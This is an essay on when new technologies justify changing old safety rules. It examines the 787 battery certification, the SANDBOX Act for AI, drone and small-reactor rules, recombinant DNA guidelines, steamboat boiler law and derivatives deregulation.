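The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, after its 183 passengers and 11 crew had left. One of the eight cells in the auxiliary power unit's battery had short-circuited, and thermal runaway had spread to the other seven. Firefighters removed the battery about 80 minutes after the first call, and one of them suffered minor injuries. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed on a flight to Tokyo, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu.

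The world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of even one venting in that time was about one in 200. The two that occurred put the rate at nearly 400 times the estimate. They discredit the estimate, though two events are too few to establish the true rate.

The FAA grounded American 787s the same day, and authorities in other countries grounded theirs. Later tests showed that the nail test had proved little. GS Yuasa had used a pre-production battery at a mild temperature and had not electrically grounded its case, as it would be on the aircraft. When the NTSB and the testing company Underwriters Laboratories repeated the experiment at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C), every cell went into thermal runaway. Japanese investigators repeated it on three batteries. The runaway spread in the two that were electrically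 grounded, one of them at only 86°F, but not in the third.

Although the procedure was designed for new technology, engineers assumed that the lithium-ion battery was like older ones when setting its temperature limit. Boeing set the limit at 158°F because that was the limit for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft. The NTSB's tests found that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F, but French investigators disputed this figure because the heating was too slow for the instrument to measure reliably.

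The NTSB criticised Boeing's reasoning more than its arithmetic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a thermal runaway would stay in one cell, but never stated that assumption or considered what would happen if it were wrong. The guidance Boeing said it was following recommended extra caution where there was little evidence. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers both reviewed the assessment without noticing the problem. No document linked each special condition to the evidence that would show Boeing had met it. Partly for this reason, the FAA approved a test programme in which nobody forced a cell into thermal runaway, although the second condition was about thermal runaway.

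The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to design against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice. But a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded in 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways of catching problems before and after certification. The claim about problems after certification is easier to accept, since the FAA grounded the fleet nine days after the first fire.

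Nobody found out what caused the first short circuit. The redesigned 787 battery included changes to make a short circuit less likely, but its safety no longer depended on preventing one. Engineers put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a sealed steel box, with a duct to carry smoke and heat out of the aircraft. The FAA ordered these changes in April 2013, and the 787 then returned to service.

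Boeing got no exemption for using a new technology, and the FAA had recognised the main danger six years before the fires. The FAA's second condition prohibited what later happened in Boston. The weakness was in the evidence the FAA accepted as proof of compliance. This risk is greater with new products, because a regulator with little experience of a technology will struggle to tell good evidence about it from bad. The NTSB therefore recommended that a panel of independent experts advise the FAA on new technology, starting as early as possible in certification.

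### Four kinds of mismatch

The 787's batteries raised a safety problem that the existing rules did not cover, but a new product can fit badly with old rules for other reasons. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, classify the ways new businesses conflict with existing regulation. They argue that any set of rules is based on assumptions about the kind of firm it will regulate, and that problems arise when a different kind appears.

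They call the first type of collision an End-run. A firm argues that its technology or business model puts it outside the rules for its established rivals, even though it poses many of the same dangers. Uber, for example, said that it was not a taxi company.

In what they call an Exemption, the firm clearly fits an exception already in the law but uses it on a scale lawmakers never expected. For example, American housing law exempts some people who rent out rooms in their own homes from its ban on discrimination. The exemption mattered little when those people advertised in newspapers, but it mattered much more once Airbnb had turned spare rooms into a vast market.

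A Gap is a new problem that no existing regime covers without a strained reading of the law. Advertising based on people's internet searches is an example. A Solution is a product that existing rules obstruct even though it is better for the public than the products those rules were written for. Rooftop solar panels are a Solution if their owners have to go through procedures designed for electricity companies.

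A business can fit more than one type, and people with a stake will disagree about which. Biber and colleagues expect Uber to present itself as a Solution and taxi companies to call it an End-run. Both descriptions rely on a claim that the business is different, so that claim alone cannot establish which is right. It helps to ask what harm the old rule was meant to prevent, and whether the new product causes that harm, avoids it or causes a different one.

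Regulators can then keep the new business out (Block), let it operate outside the old rules (Free Pass), apply the existing rules to it (OldReg), or write new ones (NewReg). Biber and colleagues recommend starting from neutrality, so that a firm is neither favoured nor penalised for how it organises its business. Regulators can depart from neutrality to protect health, safety, privacy or other public interests. They should also consider whether to compensate people who relied on the old system, such as taxi drivers who had paid for licences.

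Special conditions mix OldReg and NewReg, since the FAA applies its ordinary rules (OldReg) to most of the aircraft and writes new ones (NewReg) for the novel part. The comparison is loose because Biber and colleagues study business models and set aside general technological advances such as 3-D printing. Neutrality also differs from equivalent safety, because a regulator could treat old and new firms alike by being lax with both.

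### Waivers and the Cruz bill

A regulatory sandbox is a temporary, partial Free Pass. The government suspends or relaxes certain rules so that firms can try out a product under supervision and officials can see whether the rules were needed. Some sandboxes impose strict conditions, but the concept does not require as much protection as the suspended rules provided.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a regulatory sandbox for AI. Under the SANDBOX Act, AI developers could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change federal regulations while they test a product or offer it temporarily (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). A waiver would last two years, and the office could renew it up to four times,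 according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. A company could therefore be exempt from a rule for up to ten years.

The bill's supporters say that some federal rules are outdated or inflexible. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promises safeguards against risks to health and public safety and against fraud. The bill-tracking site LegisTrack lists several: review by the agency responsible for the rule, a binding written agreement, disclosure to consumers, and a way to revoke the waiver. Congress would also receive regular reports and could use them to amend or repeal rules that had proved unnecessary. Consumer groups objected to the length of the waivers, as the NCLC's *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz)* records. (The NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center.)

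Neither list of safeguards requires the product to be as safe as one that follows the waived rule. An agency might add that requirement to the written agreement, which would make the waiver work much like a finding of equivalent safety. Otherwise, the people who use the product or are affected by it would bear some of the risk. That may be acceptable if the rule protects nobody, as with a form that serves no purpose for AI, but a firm's statement that its product is new doesn't show that a rule has no purpose.

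In aviation, an experimental certificate lets a company test an aircraft that does not yet meet the standards, but the company may not carry paying passengers. Drug trials likewise expose only volunteers who have been told of the risk. A sandbox that allows sales to the public is harder to justify, because customers may not understand what protection they have lost, and people who bought nothing may also be harmed.

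As of June 2026, the bill had no co-sponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*. PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act* placed it in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a supporter would have to reintroduce it.

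## When was an industry right that the rules did not fit it?

Regulators sometimes replace an old rule because they agree it does not suit a new product. American regulators did so for small drones and for a nuclear plant made up of many small reactors. Biologists in the 1970s won a related argument about gene splicing, though they were resisting new rules.

### Small drones

American law treats any device made or used for flying as an aircraft. With few exceptions, an aircraft needs registration and an airworthiness certificate, and its pilot needs a pilot's certificate. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains that the agency had designed both certificates for aircraft with people on board. Yet someone who wanted to sell photographs taken from a small drone needed the same licence as a charter pilot, which takes at least 250 hours of flying,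 a practical test and a medical certificate.

Raphael Pirker argued that the aircraft rules did not apply to his drone. In October 2011 he flew a remote-controlled Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia to take aerial pictures for a paying client. According to the NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the FAA alleged that he flew it at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving vehicles in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to get out of the way. The FAA demanded $10,000 for careless or reckless flying.

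Pirker replied that the Zephyr was a model aircraft. Since 1981 the FAA had only asked model flyers to follow voluntary standards, such as staying below 400 feet. An administrative law judge agreed with him in March 2014, reasoning that the FAA's reading of the law would make a paper aeroplane an aircraft. The NTSB, which hears appeals, reversed the decision that November. It held that the legal definition covers any device used for flight, with or without a pilot inside, and that model flyers had never been allowed to fly recklessly under the FAA's voluntary guidance. The board sent the case back for a hearing on what Pirker had done. He settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation.

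Pirker made a broad claim and lost. The ban on reckless flying exists to protect people and property, and a drone with no one on board can still hit a pedestrian. But the NTSB accepted that some aviation rules might make no sense for model aircraft flown for fun, and it pointed to the FAA's formal procedure for requesting exemptions. The ruling therefore still allowed the narrower claim that particular certificates did not suit small drones.

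Congress had opened the way for that claim in 2012 by telling the Secretary of Transportation to decide which drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, based on their size, weight, speed and capability, how near they flew to airports and crowds, and whether the operator could see them. The FAA eventually argued in some detail against requiring its own certificates for some drones.

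Low weight was one reason to give small drones different rules from other aircraft, but it didn't justify having no rules. A typical light aircraft weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off, while a small drone weighs less than 55 pounds and carries nobody, so a drone crash usually does far less damage. But a 55-pound drone flying at 100 miles an hour has about as much energy as a one-tonne car moving at 16 miles an hour, and could easily kill someone.

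The FAA also found that the old requirements did little about two dangers peculiar to drones. An operator on the ground can't look out of a cockpit for other aircraft, as a 1968 rule assumes a pilot can. The radio link to the drone can also fail, leaving nobody in control. Ordinary pilot training taught people to fly from a cockpit and prepared them for neither problem, so drone operators were paying for a licence that brought little safety benefit.

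Before it had a general rule for drones, the FAA issued thousands of exemptions for flights within the operator's sight, each with conditions attached. The rule it published in June 2016 largely follows those conditions, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes legal commentary. By then the agency could draw on experience of real flights as well as 4,600 public comments.

The 2016 rule dropped the airworthiness certificate, whose expense and delay could have been a "show stopper" for some manufacturers, according to the aviation news site AINonline (2016). Instead, the rule requires the operator to check the drone before each flight and stay within limits that address the dangers the FAA had identified. The drone must remain close enough for someone to see it without binoculars, give way to other aircraft, and stay below 400 feet unless it is near a tall structure. It may not exceed 100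 miles an hour, fly at night, or pass over uninvolved people who have no shelter.

Much of the ordinary regime still applied. Owners had to register their drones, and the FAA could inspect them. Operators still needed a certificate, but it was a new kind. To get it, they had to pass a knowledge test and a security check, at an estimated cost of $150. They had 10 days to report any accident that caused serious injury or at least $500 of property damage. They could apply for a waiver of most of the limits by showing that the flight would be safe.

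The FAA later revisited its restrictions on flying at night and over people, in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021). The line-of-sight limit has proved harder to replace. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the limit suited the low-risk flights of 2016 but hinders inspections after disasters, which may need to cover dozens of miles. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

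Pilots of crewed aircraft have reason to object to that proposal, because in some cases a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone, reversing the 2016 rule. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions. On 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under government review. The delay is understandable, because the 2016 rule relied on human eyesight to prevent collisions. A drone beyond the operator's sight needs another way to avoid aircraft, and the good results of flying within sight don't show that one exists.

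### Small reactors and Part 53

*NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how several NRC rules fitted NuScale Power's reactor design badly. The NRC had developed its licensing rules mainly for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. NuScale's reactors also use ordinary water, but they are small, and up to 12 of them, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, sit partly submerged in a shared pool. Natural circulation moves the water through each reactor, and the plant needs neither emergency diesel generators nor pumps to inject cooling water after an accident.

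One of the rules set the number of people in the control room. It required a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, so a 12-reactor plant would have needed 12 people at the controls. Its table of minimum staffing also stopped at two reactors per control room. In 2015 NuScale proposed that six licensed operators run all 12 reactors from one room.

NuScale had to show that six people could run a 12-reactor plant from one control room. It commissioned a control-room simulator that modelled the plant in real time with software from Idaho National Laboratory, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC staff found that automation kept the operators' workload manageable and that overview screens and alarms helped them keep track of the plant. The staff also warned that automation can create new kinds of error, by malfunctioning or by confusing operators, but concluded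 that NuScale had considered this properly and that parts of its control-room design reduced the risk.

The NRC approved six operators and wrote a staffing table for the design into its regulations, so a company that builds the plant does not need to ask for an exemption. The NRC dropped only the assumption that each reactor needs its own operator, and kept the rule's purpose of having enough qualified people to run the plant safely.

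NuScale also asked the NRC to excuse its design from a leak test. A reactor's containment is the shell that should hold radioactive material in after an accident, and the ordinary rules require a periodic test of how much the whole shell leaks under pressure. NuScale's containment is a compact steel vessel that inspectors can examine all over, inside and out. Engineers fill it with water at its design pressure and look for leaks before it enters service, and at each refuelling they test the places where pipes and cables pass through. The NRC agreed that these checks would serve the same purpose as the periodic test.

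NuScale was right about some rules, but it did not prove its case to the NRC on others. Water boils in long tubes inside the plant's steam generators, and the flow can surge back and forth. NuScale first said that devices at the tube inlets would rule out such surges. In later versions of its application, it said only that the devices would reduce the surges to acceptable limits, and then that they would reduce the potential for them. NuScale had tested various designs of the devices, but only with water flowing steadily forwards. If a device broke, it could damage several tubes and interfere with the systems that cool the reactor. The NRC concluded that NuScale had not shown that the tubes would stay intact. It left that issue and two questions about radiation unresolved when it certified the rest of the design.

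In 2020 NuScale went on to propose a smaller minimum crew, with three licensed operators for the 12 reactors and no separate shift technical adviser. This adviser provides engineering knowledge and helps the crew understand an accident as it unfolds. According to a memo to the NRC's commissioners, the NRC had supported keeping the post because it made plants safer. NuScale replied that its control room had better displays, its reactors depended less on human action, and supervisors were better qualified than when the post began. These reasons are plausible, but they have to justify removing a source of expert advice, which is a different change from having one operator watch several reactors.

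There isn't yet enough operating experience to answer either question. Utility Dive reported that NuScale was still looking for its first American customer when the NRC approved a larger version of the design in 2025. The approved staffing level is therefore based on analysis and simulation, and no American crew has years of experience running a commercial plant of this kind.

Reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal differ more from the plants the NRC had in mind when it wrote its older rules. A 2019 law required the agency to write rules suitable for any reactor technology. The resulting rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency finished more than a year before its deadline. Part 53 is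 optional, so applicants can still use the older rules.

Part 53 in the eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), gives designers more freedom in how they meet a safety requirement. But it keeps the old principle of defence in depth, which requires a plant to have at least two independent layers of protection and forbids it from relying on any one layer alone, however strong. This matters for new technology because engineers may be wrong about how well a particular layer works.

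The change is clearest in staffing. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires each applicant to submit a staffing plan for NRC approval. If the plant relies on operators to control an accident, the applicant must support its staffing numbers with studies of how people will work there. If the plant can control an accident without them, it may use operators with a simpler kind of licence, but somebody must still monitor every fuelled reactor continuously. Licensed operators at both kinds of plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed. The plant does not have to keep the old post of technical adviser, but the crew must be able to call on someone with engineering expertise at all times.

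X-energy's gas-cooled reactors suggest that the old licensing rules were less of an obstacle than their critics supposed. Four of the reactors are to supply a chemical plant in Texas, and the company behind the project applied under the old rules. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), completed in October, recommends in the project's favour, with "acceptable variances" from the usual guidance. The old rules could evidently accommodate at least one reactor that isn't cooled by water. Part 53, the new framework, may still save later applicants a good deal of time, but it is too new to have a record from which to measure that benefit.

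Nucleation Capital, a firm that invests in nuclear companies, welcomes Part 53 in *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* as a clear framework that should bring advanced designs to construction faster and more safely. A reader worried about safety might focus instead on the final rule's timing, since it appeared during a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations ordered by the president, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates. The NRC has also proposed changes to its older reactor rules, which it wrote largely for conventional plants. Those changes may be sensible, but the older rules' poor fit with advanced designs can't justify relaxing them for conventional plants.

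In November 2026 the NRC announced that its independent committee of reactor experts would focus on new designs and other issues important to safety. The change is partly meant to help the agency meet the president's "aggressive" licensing timelines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, and it keeps outside experts reviewing the designs a regulator knows least about. The risk is that officials will treat a design as familiar too soon.

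### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and copy the result inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Her plan led to a first safety conference in 1973 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

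No safety regime specifically covered such experiments. Many of the people doing them were biochemists, who had less experience of handling dangerous organisms than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause two kinds of work. According to *Trust in Science*, one was making self-copying pieces of DNA that carried genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other was joining such pieces to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

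The pause gave scientists time to write rules. In February 1975 they met lawyers, doctors and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Containment would be strictest at first and change as methods and knowledge improved. The participants also thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any laboratory at the time.

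A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines, which the NIH issued in 1976. According to *Doomsday*, a Time article from the period, the guidelines banned the experiments that looked most dangerous and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P-1, required only standard laboratory precautions, and the highest, P-4, required an ultra-secure laboratory. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

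Many biologists soon decided that the guidelines were too strict, and they opposed bills in Congress that would have turned special rules for recombinant DNA into law. They argued that bacteria with added DNA were much like the bacteria that laboratories already handled, and so needed few rules of their own. This is a claim of sameness, the argument that a new product is so like existing ones that it needs no new scrutiny. The drone operators and NuScale, by contrast, asked to be exempted from rules written for something else.

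Testing that claim raised a question that the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky remembered from Asilomar: how could anyone find out the real danger without experimenting, and so taking at least a little risk? Donald Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued the guidelines, quotes the remark at the start of his history, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

Researchers could point first to the bacterium used in most of the work, K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence and concluded that K-12 survived poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to become a pathogen that could spread from person to person.

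NIH scientists then tested one of the feared accidents. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, so that even a small leak of live virus would show up. Under high containment, they inserted the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some other forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infection, but far less readily than the virus itself.

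The NIH had already begun to relax its rules on the basis of other evidence. Its revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, two and a half years after the originals and two months before the polyoma results were published. The results supported the change. The agency loosened the guidelines further over the next few years, and Congress passed none of the bills.

Some protections remained. The NIH kept its expert committee, research institutions kept local committees to review experiments, and riskier work still required stronger containment. When companies began making medicines with the new technique, they also had to meet the ordinary drug rules. The FDA approved human insulin from recombinant *E. coli* in 1982. The epidemic that people feared in 1974 has not happened.

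Critics disagree about whether anything went wrong and, if so, what. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it because he thought the controversy had delayed valuable research over an imaginary danger. He had a point about the delay, but nobody in 1974 had the evidence that made the danger look small in 1979, and researchers had to collect some of that evidence because of the dispute.

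Other critics think that the scientists kept too much control. The participants at Asilomar were mostly scientists, as Grace notes in a study of the conference, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Yi reports the complaint that they treated risk as a purely technical matter. He also shows that commercial interests were involved early, since Stanford had to defend its attempt to patent gene cloning while the pause and the safety debate were still going on. These criticisms don't undermine the finding that weakened *E. coli* was safer than people had feared, but an experiment about accidents can't show that nobody will misuse a technique on purpose.

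### What the successful claims had in common

The people who won these arguments objected to particular rules. NuScale objected to a staffing table and a leak test, and the FAA came to doubt that two certificates were useful for one class of aircraft. Biologists could point to the containment level for a given type of experiment. Pirker wanted none of the aircraft rules to apply to him, and he lost, even though many of the facts that later persuaded the FAA were true of his drone.

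They could also give a physical reason why the rule missed its purpose. Training for a cockpit licence did not teach people to manage a radio link. One steel vessel that could be inspected on every side did not need a test meant for shells with hidden surfaces. A bacterium that could barely survive in the gut was unlikely to start an epidemic of gut infections. Saying that an industry is new or fast-moving does not give such a reason, because it doesn't explain what the rule was supposed to prevent or why it fails to prevent it.

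Someone other than the applicant could check the evidence, though its quality varied. The polyoma experiment tested the feared event itself. The drone exemptions provided evidence from real flights under conditions close to those of the later rule. NuScale's simulator tested how people performed in a plant that did not exist. This was the weakest of these forms of evidence, though perhaps the best available before anyone builds such a plant. Checking can make a difference. The NRC refused to accept the steam-generator tests, which had left out the backward flow that might cause the damage.

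In each case, a substitute served the old rule's aim. Operators watched their drones from the ground, inspectors examined the NuScale vessel directly, and biologists worked at containment levels that matched the newer estimates of risk. These substitutes resemble the FAA's special conditions for unusual airliners, but they were usually cheaper to follow than the original rules.

A substitute for a rule is acceptable only in the circumstances that justified it. Drone companies now want to fly beyond the operator's sight, and NuScale has asked to halve its crew and drop the technical adviser. Either change may turn out to be safe, but each would remove something that made the earlier concession reasonable, so each needs its own evidence.

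## When did a claim of difference prove wrong or self-serving?

Some claims of difference kept regulators from addressing a real danger. The people who made them may have been honestly mistaken, or they may have been protecting their interests despite evidence they had seen. The harm can look the same either way, so telling the two apart depends on what each side knew at the time. Three famous failures cannot show how often such claims are wrong, because people remember disasters better than needless rules.

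### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811 and soon carried much of the trade of the American interior, but their boilers sometimes blew up. In 1824 an explosion on the Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbour, and the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, House members had virtually no information about engines or boilers, and the proposal failed. Another bill failed the next year, according to White (2019) in *Blood and Steam*.

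The case against regulating steamboats was that nobody knew why boilers burst, so Congress could not tell which rule would help, and that owners already had good reason to look after their own boats. The historian John Burke, quoted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), describes a belief that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety".

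People really didn't know why boilers exploded. According to one popular theory, water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. If that were true, a sound boiler might burst as easily as a weak one, and inspecting boilers for weakness would achieve little.

In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the House told the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Historians regard this as the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 Alexander Dallas Bache and his team tested the popular theories, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry. They showed that water did not turn into explosive gas. Many people had thought that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam caused a fatal surge in pressure,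 but the experiments showed that it lowered the pressure. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. This result mattered most for regulation because it meant that an ordinary weakness in the metal might be enough to burst a boiler, and an inspector can test for that.

The Moselle blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people according to Langlois and colleagues, or 81 according to White. Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation, which made little use of what Bache's team had learned. Local judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year but had no criteria to apply. Their only income was the $5 that a boat's owner paid for each inspection. Looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure was also close to useless. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly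 because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers. The average rates for three periods, excluding 1838, are as follows:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before any law | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 9 | 88 |
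| 1853–1860, under the second law | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues argue that steamboats were never out of control. Explosions per mile fell by more than two-thirds between 1825 and 1837, and they found no statistical evidence that the 1838 law had an effect. They credit better equipment, such as the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. By the 1840s, boiler explosions were killing fewer people per mile than American cars did in the 1920s. However, the steamboat figures leave out fires and other accidents, and the car figures count vehicle miles.

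Their argument is weaker for the years between the two laws. The average death rate rose from 78 per billion person-miles in 1839–1845 to 98 in 1846–1852, even though explosions became somewhat rarer. More crowded boats may explain the difference. Traffic nearly tripled over the whole period, and the yearly death toll rose from about 74 in 1839 to about 238 in 1852.

The 1852 law created a publicly funded federal inspection service. Every year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it, and boilers had to be made of iron stamped according to quality. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. About 10 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers in 1853, and about 114 in 1854.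 A correspondent of Scientific American, who remembered three explosions killing more than 200 people in one week, wrote that there had been comparatively few explosions since the law.

Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from the general trend by fitting an equation to explosions per mile that allowed for the passage of time, the age of the boats and crowding. It implies about 65% fewer explosions after 1852 than the earlier trend would have produced. The effect disappeared when they moved the supposed turning point to 1848 or 1850, which suggests that something changed around the time of the law. However, the doctor pump had only recently spread, and eight years is a short record. Langlois and colleagues also suspect that federal research on boilers saved more lives than federal rules did.

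Most of the evidence here shows error rather than self-interest. Before 1836 nobody could have written a well-founded boiler test, and for years afterwards many people on the rivers had not heard of Bache's results, because the institute printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from them. Owners did pursue their own interests in the details of the law. Those on the western rivers wanted the government to pay for inspections, and owners persuaded Congress to drop the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence. But many owners supported the stronger law, which would be odd if they had been using ignorance as an excuse to avoid one.

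### Privately traded derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives, including futures, trade on public exchanges overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private contracts between two parties. A common type is the swap, in which one company might pay another a fixed rate of interest and receive a variable rate in return.

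In 1993 the CFTC accepted that private, tailor-made contracts were different from futures contracts, and exempted many swaps from most of its rules, though not from the bans on fraud and manipulation. For a swap to qualify, the parties had to be institutions or others on an approved list, the terms could not be standardised, and each side had to care whether the other could pay.

Five years later Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked whether those conditions still described the market. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) reported that the face value of the main types of contract had reached $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, up 62% in 18 months. Face value exaggerates the money at risk, and the contracts' market value was nearer $860 billion. Some products were becoming standardised, and some newer users understood what they were buying better than others did. The General Accounting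 Office (now the Government Accountability Office) had found 360 substantial losses among users.

Born's document was a list of questions about capital, record-keeping, reporting to the government, and clearing, in which a central body stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either fails. The CFTC said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might even loosen its rules. Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would apply only to contracts made later.

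The reaction was still hostile. On the day Born announced the release, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt said they had "grave concerns". In a joint statement (U.S. Treasury, 1998), they questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and warned of legal uncertainty. The Securities Industry Association (SIA, 1998) argued that doing the same economic job as a future was not enough reason to regulate a swap as one. Banks and their regulators also said the business might move abroad, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

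The legal worry had some substance. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, so if a court decided that swaps were futures, the losing side in a swap might refuse to pay by arguing that the contract was illegal. But Congress could have settled the legal status of swaps while still requiring dealers to hold capital or report their positions.

Born told Congress in July 1998 that a bill before the House would stop her agency, the CFTC, from acting even in a market emergency (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). An emergency followed in September, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions and some of the most sophisticated managers in finance, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for its creditors to rescue it. Congress nevertheless put a temporary stop that autumn on new CFTC rules for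 swaps.

Born had left by November 1999, when the heads of the four agencies unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most private financial derivatives between large or expert parties from the law that the CFTC enforced. Their recommendation appeared in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* quotes its central claim, that sophisticated parties "simply do not require the same protections" as ordinary investors. They also thought that financial derivatives were harder to manipulate than contracts on physical goods. Congress broadly followed this advice in December 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains.

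Both reasons were plausible answers to particular dangers. An expert buyer is harder to cheat than a pensioner, and nobody can corner the market in interest rates by hoarding them like a physical good. But neither reason deals with what happens to everyone else when a big dealer cannot pay. Even if both parties to a contract are experts who understand it well, they have little incentive to spend money protecting strangers. Officials knew about this danger because they had watched Long-Term Capital Management nearly fail a year earlier.

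The downfall of the insurer AIG exposed a gap left by the exclusion. One of its subsidiaries sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance in that the seller promises to pay if a bond or loan goes bad. AIG sold this protection on securities built from American mortgages, and no rule required it to set aside reserves as it would for ordinary insurance. When the securities lost value, the banks that had bought protection demanded cash as security, as their contracts allowed. These customers had protected themselves well, as the 1999 report assumed they would, but their demands helped bring AIG down because it could not find enough cash. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

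Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the wider collapse. According to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, the commission's majority concluded in 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives "contributed significantly to this crisis" and called the 2000 law a key turning point. It also blamed heavy borrowing, careless mortgage lending and the agencies that rated the securities. Gary Gensler had testified in 2010 that derivatives played "a central role" (*Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). He chaired the CFTC at the time, and it was about to gain power over them.

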